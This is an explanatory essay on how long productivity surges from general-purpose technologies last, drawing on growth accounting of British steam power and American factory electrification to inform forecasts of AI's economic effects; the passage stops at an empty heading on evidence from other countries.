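# How long productivity boosts from general-purpose technologies last, and what that means for AI timelines

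## What a productivity boost is and what it means for one to last

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, electricity and computers each made productivity, the amount people produce from a given amount of work and equipment, grow faster. In each case growth later slowed. If AI also speeds up the economy, it is unclear how long the faster growth would last.

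How long productivity boosts last matters to economic forecasters and to people who study the risks of AI. In some of their scenarios, and in some forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability (AI timelines), AI raises the pace of growth or research and keeps it there for years. But growth in output per hour across an economy is different from the speed of AI research. Output per hour depends on how millions of firms use a technology. AI research happens in a small number of laboratories, and it could speed up a great deal while the wider economy hardly changed.

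In November 2026 AI's effect on the wider economy was still slight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had a small effect on American productivity growth, though they think large and persistent effects are likely. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom in data centres and the rise in share prices that came with it have together raised US output by about 0.6 percent. They did so by increasing demand, as firms ordered buildings and machines and shareholders who had become richer spent more. Most of that increase would disappear if the construction stopped and share prices fell. A productivity gain, by contrast, changes how much an hour of work can produce, and Furman sees only small and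 debatable signs of one.

### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, with output adjusted for changes in prices. It can rise because people have more equipment, because they have more skill, or because the same people with the same equipment get more done. Growth accounting is the method that economists use to split the total among these sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), its annual release of the official US figures, treats labour productivity growth as approximately this sum:

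labour productivity growth = (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in labour quality) + growth in total factor productivity

Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked. Labour quality covers changes in the age, education and other characteristics of the workforce. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of growth that more or better labour and capital do not explain. The cost shares are the weights because, as Fernald (2014) explains in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, firms that minimise costs use each input up to the point where its share of costs matches its effect on output. If capital accounts for 40 percent of costs, 1 percent more capital yields about 0.4 percent more output.

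Suppose that in one year output per hour rises by 2.0 percent, capital per hour by 2.5 percent and labour quality by 0.5 percent. If capital's share of costs is 40 percent and labour's is 60 percent, capital deepening contributes 1.0 percentage point of the growth in output per hour and labour quality contributes 0.3 points. The remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth. Statisticians calculate TFP growth by this subtraction, so any error in the other terms ends up in it.

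Real figures for American businesses outside farming break down the same way. In 2024 labour productivity grew by 3.0 percent, of which capital deepening contributed about 1.1 points, labour quality 0.3 and TFP 1.5. In 2025 it grew by 2.2 percent, with contributions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, so most of the slowdown came from TFP. The contributions don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

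The drop in TFP doesn't show a drop in technical progress, because TFP also reflects other things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among them, and the business cycle affects TFP too. In a recession machines stand idle and staff have less to do, so output falls by more than measured inputs do. Fernald found that US TFP fell by about 5 percent, relative to its trend, in the recession that began at the end of 2007, and then quickly bounced back. He adjusts for changes in how hard firms work their people and machines, which he estimates from hours per worker. One strong or weak year of TFP is therefore poor evidence about any technology. A productivity surge here means a period of several years in which productivity grows clearly faster than before.

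AI can add to both capital deepening and TFP. A company that fills a building with AI servers adds to capital deepening. If its staff then produce more than the servers' cost would account for, the excess counts as TFP. Spillovers, which are productivity gains in firms or industries that did not pay for the underlying invention, also count as TFP because the firms that benefit have no matching cost in their books. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) treats open-source software and shared data this way, as TFP growth in the part of the economy that produces new knowledge.

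The same arithmetic explains why a new technology adds little at first, even when it improves quickly. An industry contributes to national TFP growth roughly in proportion to its size. If the makers of a new machine raise their TFP by 20 percent a year but account for 0.5 percent of the economy, they add 0.1 points to growth. At 4 percent of the economy, they would add 0.8 points. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to contribute sooner than earlier technologies because software production already makes up about 4 percent of output in some economies, a share that steam engine production took about a century to reach.

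### General-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), which lists three features. Many industries can use the technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third feature innovational complementarities.

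The third feature is what separates a general-purpose technology from one that is merely popular. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* describes it as a feedback loop between the industries that make the technology and the industries that use it. Better electric motors let a toolmaker design better tools, which raise demand for motors and give motor makers a reason to improve their motors again. In an ordinary line of research, each further improvement tends to bring a smaller gain, and the loop works against that tendency.

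The loop is slow because users have to invent things too, such as new procedures, job descriptions and factory layouts. Economists call this co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American companies in which information technology took several years to raise productivity. In their starkest example, hospitals that adopted electronic medical records eventually cut their costs if they were in places with many health-IT specialists. Elsewhere, hospitals had substantially higher costs and little benefit even six years after adoption. A general-purpose technology can therefore be widely used for years with little effect on national productivity figures.

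An invention in the method of invention is a tool or practice that makes research itself more productive. In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. The economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea in 1957 to hybrid corn, which he regarded as a method for breeding superior corn for particular localities. It made plant breeders more productive but had no use in industries such as steel. Steam and electricity had uses almost everywhere, but the classification that Bontadini and colleagues adopt does not count them as methods of invention. It counts computing and communications technology, and deep learning (the technique behind current AI), as both general-purpose technologies and methods of invention.

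| | Not a method of invention | A method of invention |
|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | Bessemer converter (for making steel), industrial robots | Hybrid corn |
| General-purpose | Steam power, electricity, self-driving vehicles | Computing and communications, deep learning |

The argument that AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention predates current systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) argued that AI may serve as a general-purpose "method of invention", and that this could matter more than its direct effect on the efficiency of existing businesses. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) found "substantial evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has the characteristics of both. A version published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026, *The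 Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, called the evidence "suggestive".

Baily and colleagues' comparison of three inventions illustrates why the labels matter for how long a boost lasts. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. That extra growth ended once nearly every workplace had electric light. The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical power into current, led to new factory designs and new products, which each spread in turn. The compound microscope made research cheaper, and Baily and colleagues expect inventions of that type to raise productivity growth for a sustained period. This is the least certain of the three cases because it depends on whether new ideas become harder to find as research proceeds.

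### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a lasting rise in how much an hour of work produces, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate of growth. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, considered the distinction fundamental to thinking about policy, and complained that people often confused the two even in sophisticated discussions of growth.

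If an economy's output per hour starts at 100 and grows by 1.5 percent a year, it reaches about 116 after ten years. If a productivity boost adds one percentage point to growth in each of those years, output per hour reaches about 128, which is 10.3 percent higher. The gain is slightly more than 10 percent because the extra growth compounds. If growth then returns to 1.5 percent, output per hour reaches about 149 after another decade, compared with about 135 without the boost, so it is still 10.3 percent higher. When economists say that a boost has decayed, they mean that the growth rate has fallen back, even though the gain in the level of output per hour is permanent.

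If the extra point had been a growth effect, the lead would have kept widening, to 22 percent after twenty years and 63 percent after fifty. During the first ten years, nobody could have used the productivity figures alone to tell the two cases apart.

Most familiar improvements produce level effects, meaning they raise output but not its long-run growth rate. In the standard growth model that Lucas reviews, output per person grows in the long run at the rate of technical change divided by labour's share of income. For the United States between 1909 and 1957, he puts technical change at about 1.05 percent a year and labour's share at 0.75, which gives growth of 1.4 percent. The saving rate does not appear in the formula, so a country that saves more ends up richer but does not grow faster in the long run. Lucas applies the same reasoning to removing trade barriers. Eliminating an inefficiency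 that costs 5 percent of output would be an enormous achievement, but spread over ten years it would add half a point a year to growth and then stop. He also quotes Edward Denison's estimate that eliminating all crime and rehabilitating every criminal would add at most 0.03 points.

However, even a single improvement with only a level effect can raise growth slightly for decades, because investment responds to it. With labour's share at 0.75, a 1 percent advance in technology immediately raises output per hour by 1 percent. It also makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital until output per hour is about 1.33 percent higher. In Lucas's version of the model, the economy closes half of the remaining gap in about eleven years.

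US history is a reason to be careful about predicting growth effects. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) reports that US income per person has grown at a stable rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply incomes nearly twentyfold. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), reproduces Jones's list of technologies that arrived in that time, including the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, personal computers and the internet. None of them changed the long-run average much. General-purpose technologies may have only level effects, raising income without lastingly raising its growth rate. Or growth might have slowed without a regular supply of them, in which case each did raise growth above what it would otherwise have been. We can't tell which is right from the average alone. The average also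 measures income per person, which depends on how many people work and for how long as well as on output per hour. Jones thinks AI could break the pattern, though he expects the tasks that remain hard to automate to slow any acceleration.

### How the speed of adoption shapes the boost

New tools usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. Suppose a free tool raises output per hour by 15 percent wherever people use it, and never improves. Once everyone uses it, the whole economy produces 15 percent more per hour, no matter how quickly the tool spread.

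The speed of adoption makes a large difference to growth along the way. The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, is steepest when half the economy has adopted. If a tool raises its users' productivity by 15 percent and takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, about 11 percent of the economy takes it up in the peak year. That adds about 1.65 percent of the starting level of productivity. Productivity has already risen 7.5 percent by then, so the boost to annual growth is about 1.5 percentage points. If the same move takes thirty years, the peak boost is about 0.5 points.

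| Share of the economy using the tool | Boost to yearly growth if 10 to 90 percent takes 10 years | Boost if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 50 percent | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 90 percent | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 99 percent | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

With fast adoption, the boost stays above half its peak for about eight years, and with slow adoption, for about twenty-four. Faster adoption gives a higher peak but a shorter boost. If a tool's quality is fixed, the boost ends sooner when everyone gets the tool sooner, although people sometimes take AI's rapid spread as a sign that its effect on growth will last.

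If the tool keeps improving, so that each user's output per hour rises by a further 1 percent every year, growth stays about one point higher after everyone has adopted it, for as long as the improvement continues. Follow-on inventions have a similar effect, which Baily and colleagues describe as a series of overlapping light bulbs. If a second tool, as useful as the first, spreads at the same fast pace ten years later, growth peaks twice, and the boost never drops below about 1.1 points between the peaks. A third and a fourth tool would extend it further. This would look like a growth effect until the supply of new tools ran out, so forecasting how long a boost will last largely means forecasting how long that supply will continue.

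The example leaves out a good deal. Real tools cost money, which lowers the total gain, and they help some workers far more than others. They also require co-invention before they raise productivity, so productivity rises later than use does.

### Dating a surge

To say how long a boost lasted, economists have to decide when it began and ended. They do this by eye, with statistical tests, or by tracing growth to a particular technology, and the answers can differ by years.

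Dating a productivity boost by eye means drawing trend lines through a chart of productivity and looking for the bends. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, a review of recent American data, compares a trend of under 2 percent a year between 2009 and 2019 with 2.5 percent now. How large a boost looks depends heavily on the baseline. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, average growth of 2.2 percent for 2019 to 2025 looks like a surge next to the 1.5 percent for 2007 to 2019, but ordinary next to 1990 to 2000, when growth also averaged 2.2 percent.

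A structural break test dates changes in productivity growth with less reliance on judgement. The analyst assumes that growth varies randomly around an average, finds the dates at which a change in that average would best fit the data, and checks whether the improvement in fit is too large to be chance. Fernald applied such a test to the American surge conventionally dated from the end of 1995 to the end of 2003. The breaks were statistically significant, but their dates depended on how output was measured. Statisticians can measure national output by adding up spending or by adding up incomes, and the two totals should agree but never quite do. The surge lasted six and a half years in the spending data, from the second quarter of 1997 to the last quarter of 2003, and ten and a half years in the income data, from the third quarter of 1995 to the first quarter of 2006.

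Fernald also cites the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, who used a regime-switching model. This type of model assumes that growth alternates between a high and a low average rate, and economists use it to estimate the probability that the economy is in each state. By Kahn and Rich's estimates, the economy was almost certainly in the low state by early 2005. The slowdown was harder to see at the time. Nearly every revision to the official data after 2005 lowered the path of labour productivity, and until 2010 the published figures showed it rising strongly throughout the recession.

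Attribution starts from a technology and looks for the productivity changes it caused. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, tied the acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to a new type of factory built around the electric dynamo. Fernald compared industries and found the slowdown of the mid-2000s among those that produced information technology or used it heavily. This method identifies a cause as well as a date, but the result depends on what the analyst counts as part of the technology. US labour productivity growth rose from 0.8 percent a year in 2012 to 2017 to 2.0 percent in 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues credit software with half of that rise and interpret its contribution as an early effect of AI, since machine learning had by then changed how people write software. Carollo and colleagues look at generative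 AI, which reached the public in late 2022, and conclude that the recent pickup probably has older causes. The choice between these definitions of AI moves the start of the boost by about five years.

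## Steam power in Britain, 1770 to 1870

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for the next sixty years. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after the patent. Most of what economists know about this comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who studied steam with the growth accounting methods that other researchers had used for computers.

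### How Crafts measured the contribution of steam

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, counted three kinds of steam equipment: the stationary engines that drove pumps and mills, railways, and steamships. For each kind he added up two effects on growth in output per worker:

contribution of steam = (share of national income earned by the equipment × growth in the equipment per worker) + (its output relative to national output × TFP growth in supplying its services)

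The first part is capital deepening. Crafts measured the growth of stationary engines by their horsepower. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1870 to 1910, and income from the engines was about 2.2 percent of national income, so capital deepening added about 0.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Crafts inferred the second part from the cost of steam power. If a horsepower gets cheaper while wages and coal prices stay the same, people must be getting more power from the same inputs. A horsepower cost a typical cotton mill near Manchester about £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. With about 9.7 million horsepower in use, the saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years.

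The table gives his results for all three kinds of equipment, in percentage points of productivity growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | negligible | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

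Railways account for almost two-thirds of steam's peak contribution to productivity growth. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 its railway capital was worth 30 percent of a year's national output. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year between 1850 and 1870 but by only 0.4 percent a year afterwards, and the contribution of railways to productivity growth fell by almost three-quarters. Of all the effects of steam, the railway boom looks most like a productivity surge with a beginning and an end, and it lasted about forty years. Steam's total contribution fell much less, because steamships and factory engines were still spreading.

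These figures include all the capital invested in steam, some of which would otherwise have gone into other projects and raised output there. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued that only the TFP part measures what an invention adds. Counting only that part cuts steam's peak contribution by about half, to 0.21 percentage points a year, according to the breakdown in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The early gains were tiny by Fogel's standard too. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate by G. N. von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

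### Why the gains came so late

For a long time Britain had very few steam engines. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) gives about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only around 1830. Even in 1870, after steam horsepower had grown almost fifty-fold, steam engines made up only about 2.5 percent of the country's capital stock.

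Steam added little to productivity growth in the early 1800s mainly because it started from a small base. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, the same rate as after 1870. But engines accounted for only 0.4 percent of national income in the earlier period, so they added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.09 after 1870.

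Engines spread slowly because steam power was expensive. The capital cost of an engine did not fall between 1800 and about 1840, and water power remained cheaper for most users. A mill near Manchester paid about £20 a year for each horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. The price of steam power had roughly halved by the mid-1850s, and by 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year.

Higher pressure eventually made steam cheap by saving coal. Watt's low-pressure engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about 5 pounds. Engineers in Cornwall had built high-pressure engines decades earlier because coal was very expensive there, and by the early 1830s the engines were saving about £84,300 worth of coal a year. Mill owners in Lancashire did not copy them because their own coal was cheap, the Cornish design had higher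 fixed costs, and textile mills needed more reliable power than it could give. High pressure made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked.

Steam power took even longer to spread in shipping. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and as late as 1870 steamship voyages of more than about 3,500 miles weren't profitable. By the 1890s better engines and lighter steel hulls had made voyages from Britain to the Far East worthwhile.

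Large parts of the economy hardly used steam. In 1870 almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services other than transport used almost none. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries associated with the Industrial Revolution, still employed only 13.4 percent of British workers in 1851. In *Growth accounting in economic history*, Crafts and Woltjer (2021) report that between 1780 and 1860 TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year in the industries that modernised and 0.3 percent in the rest. The modernised industries produced 29 percent of output, which limited how much they could raise national TFP growth.

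Records of steam power are thin between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factories began to file official returns, but the gap makes little difference to the results. Crafts (2003), in a working-paper version of *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that TFP in steam power grew between −0.6 and 1.2 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. Steam engines' output equaled about 1.7 percent of national output in 1830, so even the top of that range would have added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to national TFP growth.

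### Spillovers from steam

The figures so far leave out spillovers, such as gains from mill owners reorganising work around steam or engineers designing better machines. Crafts's 2001 paper sets an upper bound by attributing to steam all the TFP growth in industries that used it heavily. TFP in cotton textiles grew by about 2 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, and the industry produced about 10 percent of national output, so cotton contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year. A second calculation, covering cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860, gives 0.22 points.

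The true figure for those years was probably much lower than the upper bound. Inventors developed all the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Railways seem to have had little effect on where firms set up, because canals had already allowed industry to concentrate in cities such as Manchester and Birmingham. Spillovers may have been larger after 1860, a period the upper bound doesn't cover. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave factories smoother power and used less fuel, and cheaper shipping let countries specialise more.

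Even at the upper bound, steam accounts for less than half of the growth in output per person from 1830 to 1860. Its direct contribution in the 2001 paper was 0.26 percentage points a year, or about 24 percent of that growth. Adding 0.2 points for spillovers would raise the share to about 42 percent.

### A new way of inventing

British productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than economic historians once believed. Estimates from the early 1980s had TFP growing by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) uses better figures for national output and lowers the estimate to about 0.2 percent. *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth 2000) estimates TFP growth from what workers and the owners of capital and land earned, because somebody's income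 has to rise when an economy gets more output from the same inputs. It finds that TFP growth was close to zero between 1770 and 1800 and faster over the next thirty years.

Although the famous inventions did little for growth at the time, Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could do something similar. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the Industrial Revolution's new method as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products.

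In his 2020 paper, Crafts draws on the historian Joel Mokyr, who saw the key feature of the period as innovation that did not run into diminishing returns and fizzle out. People used early scientific methods to find out what worked and shared what they learned with others, who then made many small improvements to the big breakthroughs.

Patents give this account some support. Alessandro Nuvolari and Valentina Tartari ranked British patents from 1702 to 1841 by quality. Half of the top 0.5 percent dated from 1794 or earlier, while half of all patents came after 1823, so the breakthroughs tended to come about thirty years earlier. TFP growth then rose to an unprecedented 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year from 1830 to 1860. The timing fits Crafts's argument, but it can't establish that a new way of inventing caused the faster growth. In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022) called the evidence for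 such a change "largely anecdotal" and set out to improve it by studying the emergence of professional inventors.

Crafts's figures don't support the simpler explanation that steam itself drove the later growth once engines were cheap. His estimates of steam's yearly contributions from 1760 to 1910 add up to a productivity gain of a little under 30 percent. British output per hour more than tripled over the same period, so steam directly accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. Its share of TFP growth was smaller still from 1830 to 1860, when growth first picked up. Improvements in engines and railways added about 0.1 percentage points a year, out of a total of 0.6 to 0.8.

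Steam's declining contribution accounts for only about a tenth of the slowdown in productivity growth after 1873, which some economists have blamed on steam fading before electricity was ready to replace it. Growth in output per hour fell from about 2.1 percent a year in 1856 to 1873 to 1.1 percent in 1873 to 1913, while steam's contribution fell by 0.1 points. In industry, investment in steam engines contributed more after 1870 than before, 0.39 points a year compared with 0.18, while growth in output per worker fell by almost half.

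The long-run record fits the idea of a new method of invention better, but only partly. Crafts's 2019 paper divides 1830 to 2007 into long periods, leaving out the world wars and their aftermath. Output per hour grew by at least 0.7 percent a year in each period, compared with 0.3 percent from 1800 to 1830, which looks like a growth effect. But when Crafts adjusts for rising workforce skills, TFP growth from 1873 to 1913 is only 0.1 percent a year, slightly below his figure for 1800 to 1830. Britain could also adopt inventions from abroad, especially in the twentieth century, so its later growth is an imperfect measure of what changed in British workshops before 1830.

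## Electricity in the United States, 1890 to 1973

American factories began to run machines on electricity in about 1883, but this made little difference to manufacturing productivity for more than thirty years. Manufacturing TFP grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1919, and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. These are the economist John Kendrick's figures, which Crafts uses in his 2001 paper. Electricity's gains came late, as steam's did in Britain, but the surge was much sharper.

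Economic historians disagree about how much of the surge came from electricity and about whether the boost ended with the 1920s or lasted until 1973, when productivity growth slowed abruptly across the economy.

### From shafts to motors

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal bars called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of the switch to electricity, explains the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. A large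 plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, which workers had to keep oiled and tight.

At first, factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but work inside the mill went on as before.

During the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off an idle department, and they could put departments in separate wings because the shafts no longer had to connect to a central engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the savings lowered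 total costs by less than 1 percent.

With unit drive, every machine had its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines, because separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor. Each separate motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group.

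The main benefit of unit drive was a freer factory layout. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move loads anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and whole plants could more easily fit on one floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

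In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to driving their machinery with electricity. They often got 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Power for the machinery probably made up only about 5 percent of production costs, so even free power could not have saved more than that. These firms had chosen to electrify early, so they probably had more to gain than most.

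### Why the gains took forty years

Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove factory machines in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over 50 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. The economic historian Paul David made this delay well known in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared electricity and computers to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* reports that, by David's dates, electric lighting and motors did not reach the halfway mark in adoption, or affect productivity growth, until the 1920s. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, so the lag was about forty years.

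David's main explanation is "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old factory spends $80 on labour, materials and fuel to make a batch of goods, and a new electric factory would spend $70. If the new building and machines cost another $20 per batch, the new factory's total is $90, and the owner is better off keeping the old one until it wears out. This is true even if a new factory of the old type would cost more than $90 per batch in total. An owner could add motors to an old building cheaply, but the largest gains required a new layout and often a new building.

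Electricity was also expensive at first. Between 1899 and 1909, 60 to 70 percent of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on power that factories generated themselves, so many owners had to pay for a generating plant as well as the motors. David and Wright describe how this changed in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of their paper. Utilities built large central power stations and extended their lines over wider areas, and from about 1914 to 1917 the price they charged fell substantially relative to other prices. Regulation also shifted largely from town governments to the states, which helped by making it easier for utilities to raise money. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built new plants that used unit drive from the start.

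Even then, not everyone switched. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

### The surge of the 1920s

The surge reached almost all of manufacturing. David and Wright found that TFP grew faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. They use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which is even across industries, and "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered places. Harberger thought mushrooms described the late twentieth century better. David and Wright think growth in the 1920s was more like yeast, which suggests a common cause.

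Factories also began to get more out of their buildings and machines. Output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years. This is the effect one would expect from unit drive, which let firms use lighter buildings, do without shafting and keep materials moving. Output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified further.

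David and Wright's *Early Twentieth Century Productivity Growth Dynamics* (1999) uses a regression to estimate how the speed-up in an industry's TFP growth in the 1920s varied with how far the industry had adopted unit drive. By this estimate, unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, half of the total acceleration of 4.8 points.

Crafts converted this into a figure for the whole economy. Manufacturing produced about 30 percent of output, so 2.4 points there equals about 0.7 points nationally. He assumed that unit drive had no such effect outside manufacturing or before 1919. He then added the gains from investment in electrical equipment and power stations, and from more efficient production of machinery and power. The table gives his results in percentage points of growth a year.

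| Source of growth | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from unit drive in factories | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Investment by power utilities | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Investment in electrical equipment | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| TFP growth in power utilities | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TFP growth in making electrical machinery | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Excluding spillovers, electricity contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, slightly less than before 1919. The case that electricity caused a surge therefore depends on the regression used to estimate spillovers. With spillovers included, electricity accounts for 47 percent of the growth in output per person in the 1920s. Crafts may have missed some gains, since electricity could also have changed how offices worked.

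David and Wright don't think electricity produced the surge alone. In the decade before 1914, more than a million people a year came to the United States from Europe. The war stopped this, and new laws in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. Labour became scarce, and after 1920 an hour of industrial work cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes suited the new factories, where interruptions were more costly and workers had more freedom to specialise and use their own judgement.

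David and Wright see electrification and workforce improvements as largely separate developments that came together in the 1920s. A regression on motors can't fully separate them. If the industries that installed the most motors also improved their workforces the most, some of the gains from better workers would show up as gains from motors. So could some of the gains from the moving assembly line, which Henry Ford openly promoted to other manufacturers and which worked better with electric motors than with shafts.

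### How much of the surge was electricity?

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) reran the regression in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* and got a much smaller estimate. They rebuilt Kendrick's figures for 38 industries, and their main correction was for schooling. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 attending high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938, and Kendrick had missed most of the effect on the quality of labour. Counting that effect leaves less growth to attribute to TFP. On the new figures, TFP in the private economy grew 1.3 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, compared with Kendrick's 1.7 percent, and manufacturing TFP grew 4.7 percent a year in the 1920s.

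They then compared 19 manufacturing industries, as David and Wright had done. For every extra percentage point of yearly growth in electric motor power per hour of work, an industry's TFP growth sped up by about 0.19 points more. This implies that electric motors added 0.6 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, a quarter of the earlier estimate. The regression also implies that TFP growth would have sped up by 2.4 points even in an industry with no growth in motor power per hour, so much of the acceleration was common to all the industries. Differences in the growth of motor power explain only about a fifth of the differences in acceleration between industries.

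| Contribution of electricity to national TFP growth, 1919–29 (points a year) | Crafts, 2001 | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers in factories | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| TFP growth in electrical machinery and power utilities | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.23 |

On the lower estimate, electricity accounts for about 14 percent of TFP growth in the 1920s. Crafts worked on both studies, so the later estimate is partly a revision of his own earlier one. Neither is precise, because a few industries can greatly affect the result of a regression on 19.

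Part of the acceleration across industries may have been recovery from the First World War. Bakker and colleagues estimate that manufacturing TFP did not grow between 1909 and 1919. Across the economy, growth slowed by at least 2 percentage points in six industries that decade, then sped up in those industries by an average of 4.8 points in the next. From 1909 to 1929, manufacturing TFP grew by about 2.4 percent a year, much faster than the 0.7 percent of 1899 to 1909 but less than half the 1920s rate. David and Wright object that the surge was more than a rebound, since output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929. Their comparison leaves out the war years, but the 1919 to 1929 figure still includes any catching up after the war.

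#### Evidence from other countries

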